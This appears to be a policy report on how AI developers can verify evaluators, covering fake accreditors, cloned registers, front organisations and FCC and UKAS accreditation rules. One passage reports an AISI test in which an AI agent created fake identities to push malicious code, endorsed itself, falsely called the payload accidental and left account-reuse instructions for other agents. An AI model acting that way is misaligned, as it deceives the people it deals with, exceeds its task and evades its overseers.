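UK Certification and Assessment Ltd, a certifier on UKAS's list, claims accreditation from United Akkreditering Forum Ltd. UKAS says it has no link with either organisation. The London address the certifier gives belongs to a registered office service, and UKAS believes the real office is in India. UKAS does not report whether the accreditor has ever assessed anyone. A relying party would have to check who recognises the accreditor, as well as who accredited the certifier.

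In established trades, other accreditors answer that question. Under IAF's recognition arrangement, teams of peers regularly evaluated each member accreditation body, and members accepted certificates issued under one another's accreditations. An accreditor outside such an arrangement is not necessarily a fraud, since an honest newcomer might have an unfamiliar name and no recognition and still assess applicants competently. IAF's guidance warns of "parallel systems" that deceive people by falsely claiming its recognition or by using confusingly similar names and logos.

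Fraudsters can also invent a branch of a real accreditor. UKAS Saibao System Certification (China) claims to be UKAS's Chinese operation, but UKAS has no office in China. Inventing a branch takes less work than inventing a whole accreditor, because the real one already has a reputation. A quick search for the accreditor's name also would not expose the fraud, because it would turn up plenty of reassuring material about the real UKAS.

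A case from finance shows how an invented authority can claim real members. Shome (2023), in *Scam Website Adopts FinCom's Trademarks to Defraud the Public*, reports a complaint from the Financial Commission, a private self-regulatory body that handles disputes involving brokers. The commission had found a website calling itself the Crypto Exchange Association, which used information about the commission's member brokers and imitated its dispute service. The commission believed the site might be intended for fraud. A fake accreditor of AI evaluators could similarly list Larkfield as an accredited member alongside METR and Apollo Research. METR and Apollo Research would not have to cooperate or even know, and a reader who recognised their names might trust Larkfield too.

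AI evaluation is more exposed to this deception than the certification of masks or management systems is. A British buyer who sees an unfamiliar accreditor can compare it with UKAS, but no accreditor has an established role in frontier-model evaluation, so an AI developer has nothing to compare a new name with. Real accreditors will also be unfamiliar when they first appear.

Official names also keep changing, even among the top accreditation bodies. IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and its old website now refers visitors to a successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. People who knew to look for the IAF name had to learn the new one, and until they did, a fraudster could have given them a false one. The small number of evaluators offers little protection against this, because a developer may know all of them and still not know who has the right to accredit them.

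### A counterfeit copy of the register

Some time after March 2025, fraudsters put up a copy of IAF CertSearch. The *Warning* from DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, describes the copy as "almost indistinguishable from the original". DAkkS credits the discovery to the consultancy Oxebridge and refers readers to its article, "Scammers Created Fake IAF CertSearch Website Clone", for details. The warning does not give the copy's address, say who ran it or estimate how many people relied on it. The evidence that the copy existed is therefore Oxebridge's research and DAkkS's endorsement of it, and the harm the copy did is unknown.

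DAkkS blamed IAF for failing to register web addresses similar to IAF's own, including common misspellings. But DAkkS was already in dispute with IAF over the database. Its November 2024 note, *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, announced that DAkkS would not hold German certifiers to IAF's rules on using the database and warned that publishing data there might be unlawful. DAkkS's warning about the clone also promotes its own alternative, a digital symbol that protects each certificate against alteration.

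Even so, the criticism seems partly fair. Registering the most obvious misspellings costs little, and an organisation that asks everyone to trust one website should do it. But no organisation can register every address that might fool someone, and the fraudsters F6 tracked used nearly 100.

A search found no reply from IAF to the report. The closest document is its August 2025 guidance, which lists counterfeit websites and "validation services" among the more sophisticated forms of certificate fraud, and weak domain protection among the common vulnerabilities. The passage on counterfeit websites does not mention any particular incident, and IAF's members were not obliged to follow the guidance.

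A fake register harms buyers who take the trouble to check a certificate, because it may leave them more certain than before that a forgery is genuine. UKAS, IAS and BSI all direct people to some form of online verification, which is good advice as long as they reach the right site. BSI, for instance, told buyers who had the original PDF of a certificate to click the link at the bottom, but in a forged PDF the forger chooses where that link leads.

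Financial regulators have the same problem. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Bogus Website* warned of a site that carried the authority's logo, appeared to be a direct clone of the authority's own site and gave a false fax number. Registers of AI evaluators will be much smaller than CertSearch, so a developer might notice an unknown name among 30 entries that it would miss among three million. A junior official at a regulator, or a customer looking up an evaluator for the first time, probably would not notice it even in the smaller register. A new register is also easier to counterfeit convincingly than an old one, because few people remember what the real site looks like.

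### Supporting characters made by AI

Most of these deceptions become more convincing when someone else appears to confirm the story. That used to require people, so the fraudsters in F6's investigation hired callers, and some dishonest reviewers relied on accomplices at other universities. In the July 2026 test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented identities to get malicious code into a public software project, which suggests that AI could now do some of this work.

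AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions during the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious came from one Mythos 5 agent, which researched the project's maintainers and created an account to submit the code.

When the project's maintainer did not accept the submission, the agent opened a second account, posed as an independent developer and publicly endorsed its own code, according to *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026). When that failed, it claimed that the malicious part had been an accident, made superficial changes, tried again and began emailing people directly. The maintainer never approved the code. AISI also found that one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

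The agent had, in effect, supplied both an applicant and a referee. AISI did not measure what the identities cost to produce, so the conclusion that such personas are becoming cheap is inferred from how little human effort these took.

The test has several limitations. AISI ran the models in a configuration that ordinary customers cannot buy. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its task to succeed, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not be sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort, so they are closer to one case than to 19 separate ones. The deception failed, although AISI says that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

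Posing as an evaluator would take more than two accounts on a software site. Larkfield's impersonator might need past reports, staff with believable careers and former clients who answer questions. An agent could fabricate all of these, but it would have much more trouble supplying an office that a visitor can enter or a colleague who remembers sharing a panel with Larkfield's director two years ago. References from the applicant are therefore losing value faster than evidence the developer finds for itself.

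Zain Javed, chief technology officer of the security firm Citation Cyber, told Mitchell that fakes can now come with "their own supporting cast". He advises slowing down when a request arrives with a second opinion, and calling a number already on file. This is easy if the developer has worked with Larkfield before. If it hasn't, it will have no number on file and will have to ask people it already trusts whether they have ever met anyone from Larkfield. That might take an afternoon of phone calls while the field has a few dozen organisations, but it will take longer and be less conclusive once there are several hundred.

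## Front organisations with hidden owners or funders

Unlike an impostor, a front organisation can answer nearly every question about itself truthfully. Suppose a developer were considering Larkfield Labs, which a rival secretly controlled. Larkfield's name, address and accreditation number would be genuine, and a call to the number on file would reach its real office. Its staff might be excellent testers, and an assessor who watched them work would find nothing wrong. The developer would be deceived only about who decides what Larkfield does, and might never ask about that.

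Control is also harder to prove than identity. Larkfield can produce a certificate of incorporation, but no document can show that nobody is secretly instructing its director. If someone is, most of the staff may not know. The controller might leave Larkfield alone for years and then interfere with a single report, so a review of its earlier work would find only honest work.

Outside AI, a tobacco company concealed that it owned a laboratory, and a US regulator let laboratories test electronics for years without considering who owned them.

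### Who might control an evaluator

A foreign government might get Larkfield's access without owning any of Larkfield if that government's laws could force Larkfield's staff to cooperate. A rival developer could pay Larkfield through what looked like an ordinary consultancy contract.

The developer under evaluation could also secretly control Larkfield to be sure of a favourable report. In that case the developer's own vetting of evaluators, the main check in use today, gives no protection, because the developer is part of the deception. A regulator, an accreditation body or a sceptical reader would have to discover the link.

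Control can also change after the checks are finished. Larkfield might be independent when it is accredited, but its founder might sell it a year later because it is short of money. The buyer would get a respected name, existing contracts and perhaps working login keys, probably faster than it could build a reputation itself. Selling an evaluator is legitimate, but the new owner deceives developers if it hides the sale and lets them keep relying on the old answers.

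A hidden owner or funder is different from an openly declared conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ordinary conflicts among AI assessors. An assessor may depend on one company for most of its contracts, or its staff may hold shares in a former employer or hope to be hired by the company they are assessing. Any of these can soften a report even if nobody lies about who controls the assessor. The paper gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud.

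A declared conflict can therefore do serious harm, but outsiders can respond to it. Critics can object to Anthropic's payments to Accenture because they know about them, and a regulator could forbid such payments or ask for a second opinion. If Anthropic paid an evaluator secretly, nobody outside would know to object. Calling every evaluator that takes a developer's money a front would also be a mistake, because it would punish those that disclose the money and give the others a reason to hide it.

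### A tobacco company's secret laboratory

In January 1954, American cigarette manufacturers announced that they would pay for research into smoking and health. The body they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, was open about its sponsors, and a board of outside scientists reviewed its ordinary grants. But in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the industry's lawyers had also chosen "special projects" that bypassed the board and served the companies' defence in court. The public did not know that lawyers were selecting some of the council's research.

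Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary in the early 1970s. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth?* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) reconstructs the arrangement from the company's internal documents. Philip Morris wanted to know how toxic smoke was without anyone tracing the research back to the company. A Swedish professor coordinated the work and passed summaries of the results to the United States. Many people inside Philip Morris did not know about the arrangement.

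INBIFO did real toxicology research. Its unpublished experiments indicated that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, while the industry was disputing the dangers of second-hand smoke. INBIFO published only a small part of its work, and much of that suited the industry. Diethelm and Rielle campaigned against smoking, so their interpretation should be read with some care, but the evidence came from the company's own files.

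To expose the problem, someone would have had to trace INBIFO's ownership through the Swiss company or compare its published results with those it withheld. A test of its competence would not have exposed it. The files became public only when lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release them, decades after the purchase. An AI evaluator's owner could withhold results in the same way.

### Foreign control of American test laboratories

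Phones, routers and other devices that emit radio signals must meet Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules before they go on sale in the United States. For many devices, an accredited laboratory runs the tests and a certification body reviews the results and decides whether to approve the device. RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* (2025) explains that the FCC used to accept laboratories based on their technical ability, without considering who owned them. A laboratory owned by the Chinese state could therefore take part without hiding its ownership.

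The FCC changed this in May 2025 and explained why in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025). About 75% of certified devices were tested in laboratories in China. The Department of Justice warned that a compromised laboratory could collect confidential designs, overlook faults or manipulate results. A false AI evaluator poses similar dangers.

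A Chinese industry association replied that the system had worked without security incidents and that laboratories do not modify the products they test. The FCC answered that it was acting in advance against evolving risks. The case shows that foreign states controlled laboratories with privileged access, but the FCC did not show that any of them had abused that access.

The rule applies to certification bodies, test laboratories and the organisations that accredit laboratories. The FCC included accreditors because an excluded owner could otherwise control the organisation that approves the laboratories.

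Whether a body is excluded depends on its links to a "prohibited entity". A prohibited entity is either a "foreign adversary" or an organisation on any of seven US government lists, such as the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. When the FCC adopted the rule, the foreign adversaries were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

The FCC disqualifies a laboratory if a prohibited entity holds 10% or more of its shares or votes, directly or through other companies. An American trade association had suggested that the ban initially cover only laboratories wholly owned by such entities. The FCC pointed out that a certification body 99.99% owned by prohibited entities would then have passed.

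A laboratory is also excluded, regardless of shareholding, if a prohibited entity has the power to decide important matters, even if the entity has never used it. Signs of such power include control over the budget, major contracts, the handling of confidential information, or the hiring and firing of people who work with sensitive technology. The rule also covers laboratories that act on a prohibited entity's orders or get most of their financing from one.

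To let the FCC check all this, each body must certify that no prohibited entity owns or controls it. It must also name every holder of 5% or more of its shares or votes, whether or not the holder is on a list, and the FCC will publish the names. Once these duties take effect, existing bodies have 30 days to certify and 90 days to name their holders. They must report later changes within 30 days.

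If the FCC has reasonable grounds to think that a body is under prohibited control, or has filed a false certification, it sends a letter and allows 30 days for a reply. It withdraws recognition if the body does not explain or correct the problem. Device approvals that a certification body granted before its removal stay valid unless the FCC specifically sets them aside. A developer that discovered a front among its evaluators would also have to decide whether to keep relying on the front's old reports.

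### What the FCC has done since

The exclusions took effect in September 2025, but the duties to certify and to name owners needed a separate government review and were still on hold in May 2026. The FCC therefore began removing laboratories before any of them had to meet those duties. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Recognition from Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that the FCC opened proceedings against seven laboratories and declined to renew four more whose recognition had expired.

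Six of the seven laboratories replied, and five asked the FCC to reconsider, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025). One of the five, the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications Technology, did not deny that the state owned it but argued that a state-owned laboratory meeting international standards was no threat. One laboratory claimed that a German firm controlled it. A regulator and a laboratory can disagree about who controls the laboratory even when there are no nominees or secret contracts.

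In April 2026 the FCC adopted a second order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), which states that the agency had stopped recognising 21 laboratories in recent months. An FCC press release (2026) gives the number as 23, probably because it includes laboratories that applied and were refused. The order requires laboratories and certification bodies to disclose how many staff do the testing or certification and where they work. It also requires FCC staff to combine the lists of prohibited entities into one, after three certification bodies said the lists were difficult to search separately.

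The agency then voted, on 29 October 2026, to restrict laboratories by location rather than ownership. From December 2028 it will bar laboratories in countries that do not accept American laboratories on equal terms, including every laboratory in China (The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*). By the time of the vote, the share of devices tested in China had reached 82%, according to the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr.

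A rule based on a laboratory's location is much easier to enforce than one based on ownership, because location is harder to hide. But it excludes privately owned laboratories along with state-owned ones, and it makes testing more expensive. Thubron, in *The FCC wants to ban Chinese labs from certifying electronics*, puts basic tests at about $400 to $1,300 in China and $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States, and expects small manufacturers to struggle most. In 2025 the FCC doubted whether location was the right test and planned to decide after reviewing laboratories' ownership reports. Five months before the October vote, laboratories still did not have to file those reports.

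An AI developer could copy parts of this system, but the lists would help only against owners the US government had already identified. They would not include a rival developer in California or the developer whose model Larkfield was testing. The duty to name every large shareholder is more useful here because it does not depend on a list. The FCC notes that this duty could also help reveal when a manufacturer owns the body that certifies its equipment.

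### What each check can find

The most obvious check is to ask for Larkfield's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and to trace ownership through any holding companies. A dishonest owner can instead list nominees, who hold shares in their own names but privately agree to follow the owner's instructions. Eleven nominees with 4.9% each would hold 53.9% of Larkfield, and none would reach the FCC's reporting threshold. Their agreement would still break the FCC's rule on control, but nothing on the form would reveal it.

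Ownership checks also work poorly for many AI evaluators. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders, and influence over them is more likely to come through their boards and donors. For a foreign evaluator, tracing owners can require translating documents and searching in a country that has no public record of ownership. The FCC's definition of control includes being part of a foreign adversary's government, so it would probably exclude a laboratory at a Chinese state university regardless of its individual researchers.

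Checking where Larkfield's money comes from may therefore reveal more than checking who owns its shares. A developer or an accreditation body could ask for a list of every large grant, contract, loan and gift of computing time, and then ask where each funder got the money. A hidden funder can respond by donating through a foundation, or by having a friendly company buy services it does not need. It can also keep its contribution below half of Larkfield's income, the level at which the FCC would presume control, and still provide so much that Larkfield could not survive without it.

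Even honest small evaluators will struggle to answer these questions well. With twelve staff and three clients, Larkfield would depend heavily on each client even if nobody was hiding anything. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Each AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. The fund would remove the ordinary dependence on a single client. It would not stop secret payments, but any other money from a developer would then look unusual.

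Examining directors and senior staff can show who exercises the funder's influence. Useful questions include who appoints the director, who can dismiss the head of testing and who must approve a report before it is published. A front can get around these questions by having a respectable but uninformed board while an "adviser" with no formal post makes the decisions. The tobacco lawyers similarly chose research outside the council's scientific board. Interviewing staff separately is a better test than reading the organisation chart, because a tester may remember who asked for a paragraph to be removed.

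In a small field, nearly every senior person has worked for, studied with or taken a grant from someone relevant. An academic who runs a laboratory may also advise a company and sit on a government committee. Applicants need to disclose these links, but if accreditors count each one against them, the process will favour people with no experience.

Screening individuals goes further and covers employment history, debts, sanctions and perhaps nationality. It can catch a tester who still works for a rival, but a patient controller will hire people with clean records or put pressure on someone after the screening. The burden falls mainly on foreign staff, whose records take longer to check and who may be refused because of their nationality. If three of Larkfield's twelve testers could not get clearance, it would lose a quarter of its team. For staff details, the FCC requires only the number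 of staff and their business addresses, and asks for home addresses or other personal information only if it is investigating whether a laboratory has told the truth.

All of these answers go out of date, so an evaluator also needs a duty to report new owners, large funders and changes in senior staff. One think tank complained to the FCC that reviewing laboratories every two years was too slow, and the FCC pointed to its 30-day reporting rule. Even 30 days is too long for AI evaluations, because a new owner could take over Larkfield on the first day of a 20-business-day test and Larkfield could finish the work before it had to tell anyone. An AI developer would do better to require notice before the change and suspend access until it has investigated the new owner.

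That would still fail if Larkfield did not report the change, or if the buyer took only a loan and a private promise of shares later. An honest evaluator may also not know about a change further up the chain. Garmin objected that a listed company cannot always tell when an investor's stake passes 5%. The FCC agreed that for US listed companies, the 30 days would start when they actually learn of it.

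The paperwork is fairly cheap. The FCC estimates that each body will need two hours of a lawyer's time and eight hours of administration a year, which comes to $1,056. That figure does not include checking whether a declaration is true, and the FCC does not require accreditors to investigate ownership themselves. A2LA, an American accreditor, had argued that its assessors are technical experts and not financial analysts. The FCC replied that an accreditor would still be responsible for what it knew or reasonably should have known. An accreditor of AI evaluators that promised to investigate ownership would need to hire investigators, and would probably pass the cost on to applicants like Larkfield.

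A declaration is worth having even though a front will lie on it. If a former employee later reveals who really owned Larkfield, the developer can end Larkfield's access because the declaration was false, without having to prove that anyone stole anything. This works only if people can speak up safely. Those inside an evaluator, and its former clients, are most likely to notice a hidden controller and have the most to lose by reporting it. In 2026 the FCC ordered its staff to set up a confidential channel for reporting violations, after the Department of Justice warned that business relationships discourage people from raising concerns.

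### What to do when a check raises suspicion

Screening will also cast suspicion on honest evaluators, and if fronts are rare, most of the applicants it flags will be honest. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real screening programme. Suppose 200 organisations apply and two of them are fronts. The screening catches 90% of fronts and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. On average, the results would be:

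| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Honest applicants | 9.9 | 188.1 | 198 |
| Total | 11.7 | 188.3 | 200 |

About 11.7 applicants are flagged, but only 1.8, or about 15%, are fronts. A developer that refused everyone it flagged would turn away more than five honest evaluators for each front. A flag raises the chance that an applicant is a front from 1% to 15%, which justifies further inquiry and a delay in granting access, but not a refusal.

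The false alarms would also fall more heavily on foreign and academic applicants, who more often have complicated ownership and unfamiliar funders. Suppose 40 of the honest applicants were foreign and eight of the false flags fell on them. One in five honest foreign applicants would come under suspicion, compared with about one in 80 of the other honest applicants.

Failing a second check can make it much more likely that an applicant is a front. If the second check were as accurate as the first and relied on entirely different evidence, about 77% of the applicants who failed both would be fronts. In practice the checks would overlap, because a nominee with a well-prepared story may get through an interview as easily as a written form. The second check should therefore use evidence the applicant did not supply, such as the funder's own accounts or the recollections of former staff.

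Nobody has measured how often screening catches fronts posing as AI evaluators, and 90% is a generous assumption because a careful front will prepare for the questions. If screening caught only 30% of fronts, most would get through, and fewer than 6% of the flagged applicants would be fronts.

A flagged applicant should be told what the concern is and have time to answer it, as laboratories do under the FCC's 30-day letters. Larkfield might be able to explain a strange payment in an afternoon by showing the contract and naming the client. If it refused to name the client, the developer would have a much better reason to turn it away than the original flag.

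## What an accreditation body checks

Developers that vet evaluators themselves must each check every applicant from scratch. An accreditation body could do much of this work once and let everyone rely on the result. But accreditors mainly assess whether an organisation does its job well, and they learn about its identity and ownership mostly as a by-product.

The application described here is hypothetical, although the steps are real. Suppose Larkfield Labs is British and asks UKAS to accredit its network-intrusion tests.

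### Choosing a standard

According to UKAS's *Prepare for application*, Larkfield must first know which standard applies to its work and what scope it wants. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish the main candidate standards.

ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that test things by a defined method, which suits Larkfield's repeated trials. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which can rely more on professional judgement. This standard might suit an evaluator that examines a developer's safety practices, as METR did when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring system. The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA, 2026) reports that a new edition of 17020 appeared in March 2026, with a three-year transition. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products against written requirements. It fits worst because nobody has agreed what requirements a safe frontier model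 must meet.

Some work requires accreditation under more than one standard. In the EU's certification scheme for the security of chips, smartcards and software, the certifier is accredited under 17065 and the laboratory that attacks the product under 17025. Smartcard security testing is a much older field than Larkfield's, but national accreditors still had to harmonise how they assess these laboratories and define their scopes, so EA held a workshop on the scheme in April 2026.

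### The application

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires an authorised representative of the applicant to state its legal entity, name, addresses, legal status, and human and technical resources (ISO/IEC, 2017). The applicant must also describe any larger organisation it belongs to and its own activities at each site, including virtual sites. UKAS's *Gain accreditation* also requires applicants to send proof of legal status and pay a fee before UKAS processes the application.

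This step mainly tests identity. It would stop someone who had invented a company and had no papers for it, but might not stop someone applying in the real Larkfield's name, since anyone can obtain copies of many companies' incorporation documents. UKAS requires the contact person to have the organisation's authority to apply, but this helps only if UKAS confirms that authority with someone the applicant did not suggest.

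The question about a larger organisation partly covers control, but it requires much less disclosure than the FCC's ownership declarations, and a front would leave its owner out of the answer.

### Documents, visits and witnessed tests

UKAS next decides how much effort the assessment needs and who should carry it out. Its assessors check Larkfield's competence and impartiality on paper by reading its written procedures, which should cover how it designs tests, trains staff, and handles conflicts of interest. This review would catch a careless impostor, but a careful one could copy a real laboratory's manual or have an AI model write one.

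The site visit is harder to fake. According to DAkkS's *Step 3*, assessors examine documents and samples, interview staff and watch the work. The applicant must give them access to all relevant premises and records, including personnel files where necessary. UKAS's *Overview of accreditation process* (2022) includes "vertical" and "horizontal" assessments. In a vertical assessment of Larkfield, the assessor would pick one finished job and follow it from the client's first email to the final report. In a horizontal one, the assessor would check one procedure, such as storing transcripts, across many jobs. An impostor with no past clients would have to invent years of emails, logs and invoices that agree with one another.

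Then the assessor takes notes while Larkfield's staff run one of their usual tests. UAF's *Accreditation Requirements for IB*, an accreditor's rules for inspection bodies, requires the assessor to observe without influencing the outcome. This is the best test of competence in the process. It would stop almost anyone who only pretended to be able to test models, but not a front with capable staff.

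If an assessor witnessed Larkfield testing an unreleased model, the developer would have to admit the assessor as well, and someone would have to vet them. Ordinary laboratories rarely have this problem. Larkfield could demonstrate its method on a public model instead, but the assessor would then learn less about how it handles secret material. Qualified assessors would also be scarce, because most people who could judge Larkfield's work work for rival evaluators or the developers it tests. The accreditor would therefore need to manage conflicts of interest among its assessors.

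Accreditation bodies check impartiality less thoroughly than competence. An assessor can ask who Larkfield's clients are, whether any of them can change a report, and what happens when a client complains. The answers reveal ordinary conflicts of interest that Larkfield has overlooked or handled badly, but they reveal a hidden controller only if somebody makes a mistake or decides to disclose it.

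### The decision and the published scope

The assessors recommend whether to accredit Larkfield, and an independent decision-maker decides. According to UKAS's *The Accreditation Decision-Making Process*, the decision-maker checks whether the records support the recommendation and whether the team sampled the scope adequately. This makes it harder for an applicant to get accredited by charming or bribing one person. But the review checks the assessors' work more than it checks Larkfield, and the decision-maker sees mostly what the assessors recorded, so a deception that fooled them will probably go undetected.

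UKAS then publishes a schedule listing what the accreditation covers. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, for instance, is two pages long. It lists testing of the "Security of IT Products and Systems" under ISO/IEC 17025 and ties the work to the rules of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A reader checking whether KPMG's accreditation covered experiments on an unreleased AI model would find no mention of them. The schedule is therefore the main protection against an evaluator that overstates a genuine accreditation, provided people read it.

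A precise scope goes out of date quickly in a field where methods change every few months. Accreditors can offer a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory adopt new or revised methods within set limits without a fresh assessment each time. DAkkS is extending this option to all its accreditation activities, according to its *News Archive*. Larkfield would probably need a flexible scope, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether its newest test falls within the limits.

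### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

UKAS works in a four-year cycle, with surveillance between full assessments. Kenya's accreditor, KENAS, returns after six months and then every year, according to its *Accreditation Process*. Surveillance mostly tests whether the laboratory is still competent. If Larkfield's five best testers left to join a developer, the assessors should notice that nobody remaining could do the work.

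A front would usually have time to prepare for a surveillance visit, because UKAS normally books these three or more months ahead, according to its charging terms on the government procurement site Contracts Finder. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* provides for unannounced assessments, which would be more useful against a front, especially one that had hired people for the day of the first visit.

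UKAS's *Apply for accreditation* shows that UKAS has a procedure for bodies to report a new owner, name or legal entity. This would reveal a sale of Larkfield only if the sale was reported. If UKAS later learned of a concealed sale, it could suspend Larkfield's accreditation while it investigated, or withdraw it. After either step, Larkfield could no longer truthfully claim to be accredited.

These checks cover only organisations that apply for accreditation. Someone who puts Larkfield's accreditation number on a false website never goes through them. Accreditation helps against that person only by creating a genuine record that a developer can compare with the claim.

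### Who checks the accreditor

UKAS has to show that it meets ISO/IEC 17011. In Europe, EA arranges this through peer evaluation, in which staff from other national accreditors examine the accreditor. According to EA's *Peer evaluation*, the accreditor applies for recognition in particular fields, such as testing or inspection. A team reads its procedures, visits its office and watches its assessors at work. The team then writes a report with a recommendation, and a council of EA members decides.

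An accreditor invented to sell certificates would have trouble with this, since it would have no real assessments for the team to watch. The evaluations are also fairly thorough. The 16 that EA's members carried out in 2024 took 1,241 working days, or about 78 each. EA planned 21 for 2026 and had completed 12 by the end of June.

Accreditors judge each other, which is the obvious weakness. Sergio Guzzi leads evaluation teams and works for Accredia, the Italian accreditor, which was due for re-evaluation in the second half of 2026. People in that position have a reason to be lenient. The European Commission and member states oversee the system, which may help, but they don't sit in on every evaluation.

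Accreditors that pass can sign EA's mutual recognition agreement, and 44 of EA's 47 members have signed. Each signatory promotes acceptance of results from bodies that the others have accredited, so a buyer in Norway should not need a Norwegian accreditor to examine Larkfield again.

Recognition covers only the fields that peers have evaluated, and adding a field is slow. Biobanking, the storage of biological samples for research, has had an ISO standard since 2018, for example. EA had trained evaluators by 2023 and began evaluations in late 2025. In mid-2026 it still hadn't launched recognition, because at least two members must pass their evaluations first. Without an agreed standard for AI evaluation, an accreditor could try to treat AI evaluation as a kind of laboratory testing, which its existing recognition already covers. But then its peers might approve the work even if nobody on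 their team knew how to test a model.

### The new global body and Germany's position

EA's own work needs outside recognition too. Until the end of 2025, this recognition came from IAF and ILAC, an older association of accreditation bodies that dealt mainly with laboratories. IAF's successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), now does the work of both. ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes it as a society registered in New Zealand, with 159 members by October 2025. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* assures laboratories that the IAF and ILAC marks remain valid during the transition, so an old mark on Larkfield's certificate would be no reason for suspicion.

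Germany at first refused to join the new organisation. In February 2025 its Accreditation Advisory Board recommended that DAkkS stay out for the time being, and DAkkS's *German Accreditation Advisory Board* (2025) gives the reasons. EU law forbids national accreditors to operate for profit, and the organisation's statutes seemed to allow it. The European Commission had also written that EU rules on mutual recognition would not apply to agreements made within the organisation. DAkkS also objected that no government had yet legally recognised it.

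DAkkS's remaining objection, which matters most for AI, is that laboratories and certifiers could become voting members of the new organisation and would then help write the rules for the accreditors that supervise them. An accreditor of AI evaluators would also be tempted to give them a vote, because they know more about the work than anyone else, but it could take their advice without doing so.

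By the autumn EA's other members had joined Germany in demanding changes, and EA threatened to consider withdrawing, according to DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* (GLOBAC was an earlier short name for Global ACI). Legal experts reached a compromise in November, and on 27 December 2025 DAkkS sent a letter of intent to join. It attended the April 2026 meetings as an observer, and DAkkS (2026) said that Germany's economics ministry would make the final decision.

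A revised constitution for Global ACI was due for a vote on 18 June. EA's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) reports that the revised constitution gives national law precedence over Global ACI's requirements and bars Global ACI from competing in the market. EA's summary does not mention the votes of laboratories and certifiers. By late September DAkkS had announced that it was applying for membership, so the claim that Germany refuses to join is out of date. DAkkS's news archive did not yet list an admission.

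The dispute shows that membership is an imperfect test of an accreditor. A developer that treated every accreditor outside Global ACI as bogus would have rejected Germany's national accreditor in early 2026. Membership also does not oblige anyone to accept a certificate. DAkkS points out that the global arrangement leads to mutual recognition only where a law or private contract refers to it. An AI developer could therefore state in its contracts which accreditors it will accept, and for which scopes.

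### What the AI schemes cover

Three schemes for people who check AI might be mistaken for accreditation of frontier-model evaluators.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | Who checks them | Does it reach frontier-model evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | An accreditation body | No, they audit a company's procedures |
| CREST's Security Testing of AI | Cybersecurity firms that test systems containing AI | CREST | Partly, where the question is whether someone can attack the system |
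| AEF-1 | Third-party evaluators and the conditions they work under | Nobody from outside, since evaluators report on themselves | Yes, but it does not certify competence |

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* quotes a BSI director who warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification, so it may benefit from stricter entry rules, but the worry is reasonable because hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and many of them also develop AI. The standard would do little for Larkfield, because a certifier could meet it without ever sending a model a prompt.

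CREST, an international cybersecurity nonprofit, launched its AI testing standard on 25 August 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). According to IoT Insider, CREST assesses areas including the testers' skill, their methods and tools, the firm's quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. A firm must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) or apply for it at the same time. A separate CREST standard from July covers firms that use AI in their own penetration tests, but does not cover whether they can test an AI system.

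CREST's accreditation is the closest of the three to one Larkfield could use, but it covers a different kind of test. A CREST-accredited tester might check whether an attacker can trick a bank's AI assistant into revealing account details. The test would cover the assistant's instructions, data sources, memory and connected tools as well as the model. Larkfield, however, wants to know whether the model itself can attack a bank. Some of the skills overlap, but CREST's standard is not designed to assess tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming or biological knowledge. CREST is also not a national accreditation body, so EA's peer evaluations do not cover it.

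AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the right kind of work, but an impostor could answer its questions as easily as an honest evaluator could. The standard would guard better against impostors if an outside assessor checked the answers.

### Whether competing auditors go easy on their clients

Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants governments to set safety standards and license independent verification organisations to apply them. Developers that volunteered would choose an organisation to certify them and would gain some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Freedman hopes this would keep the technical facts separate from politics.

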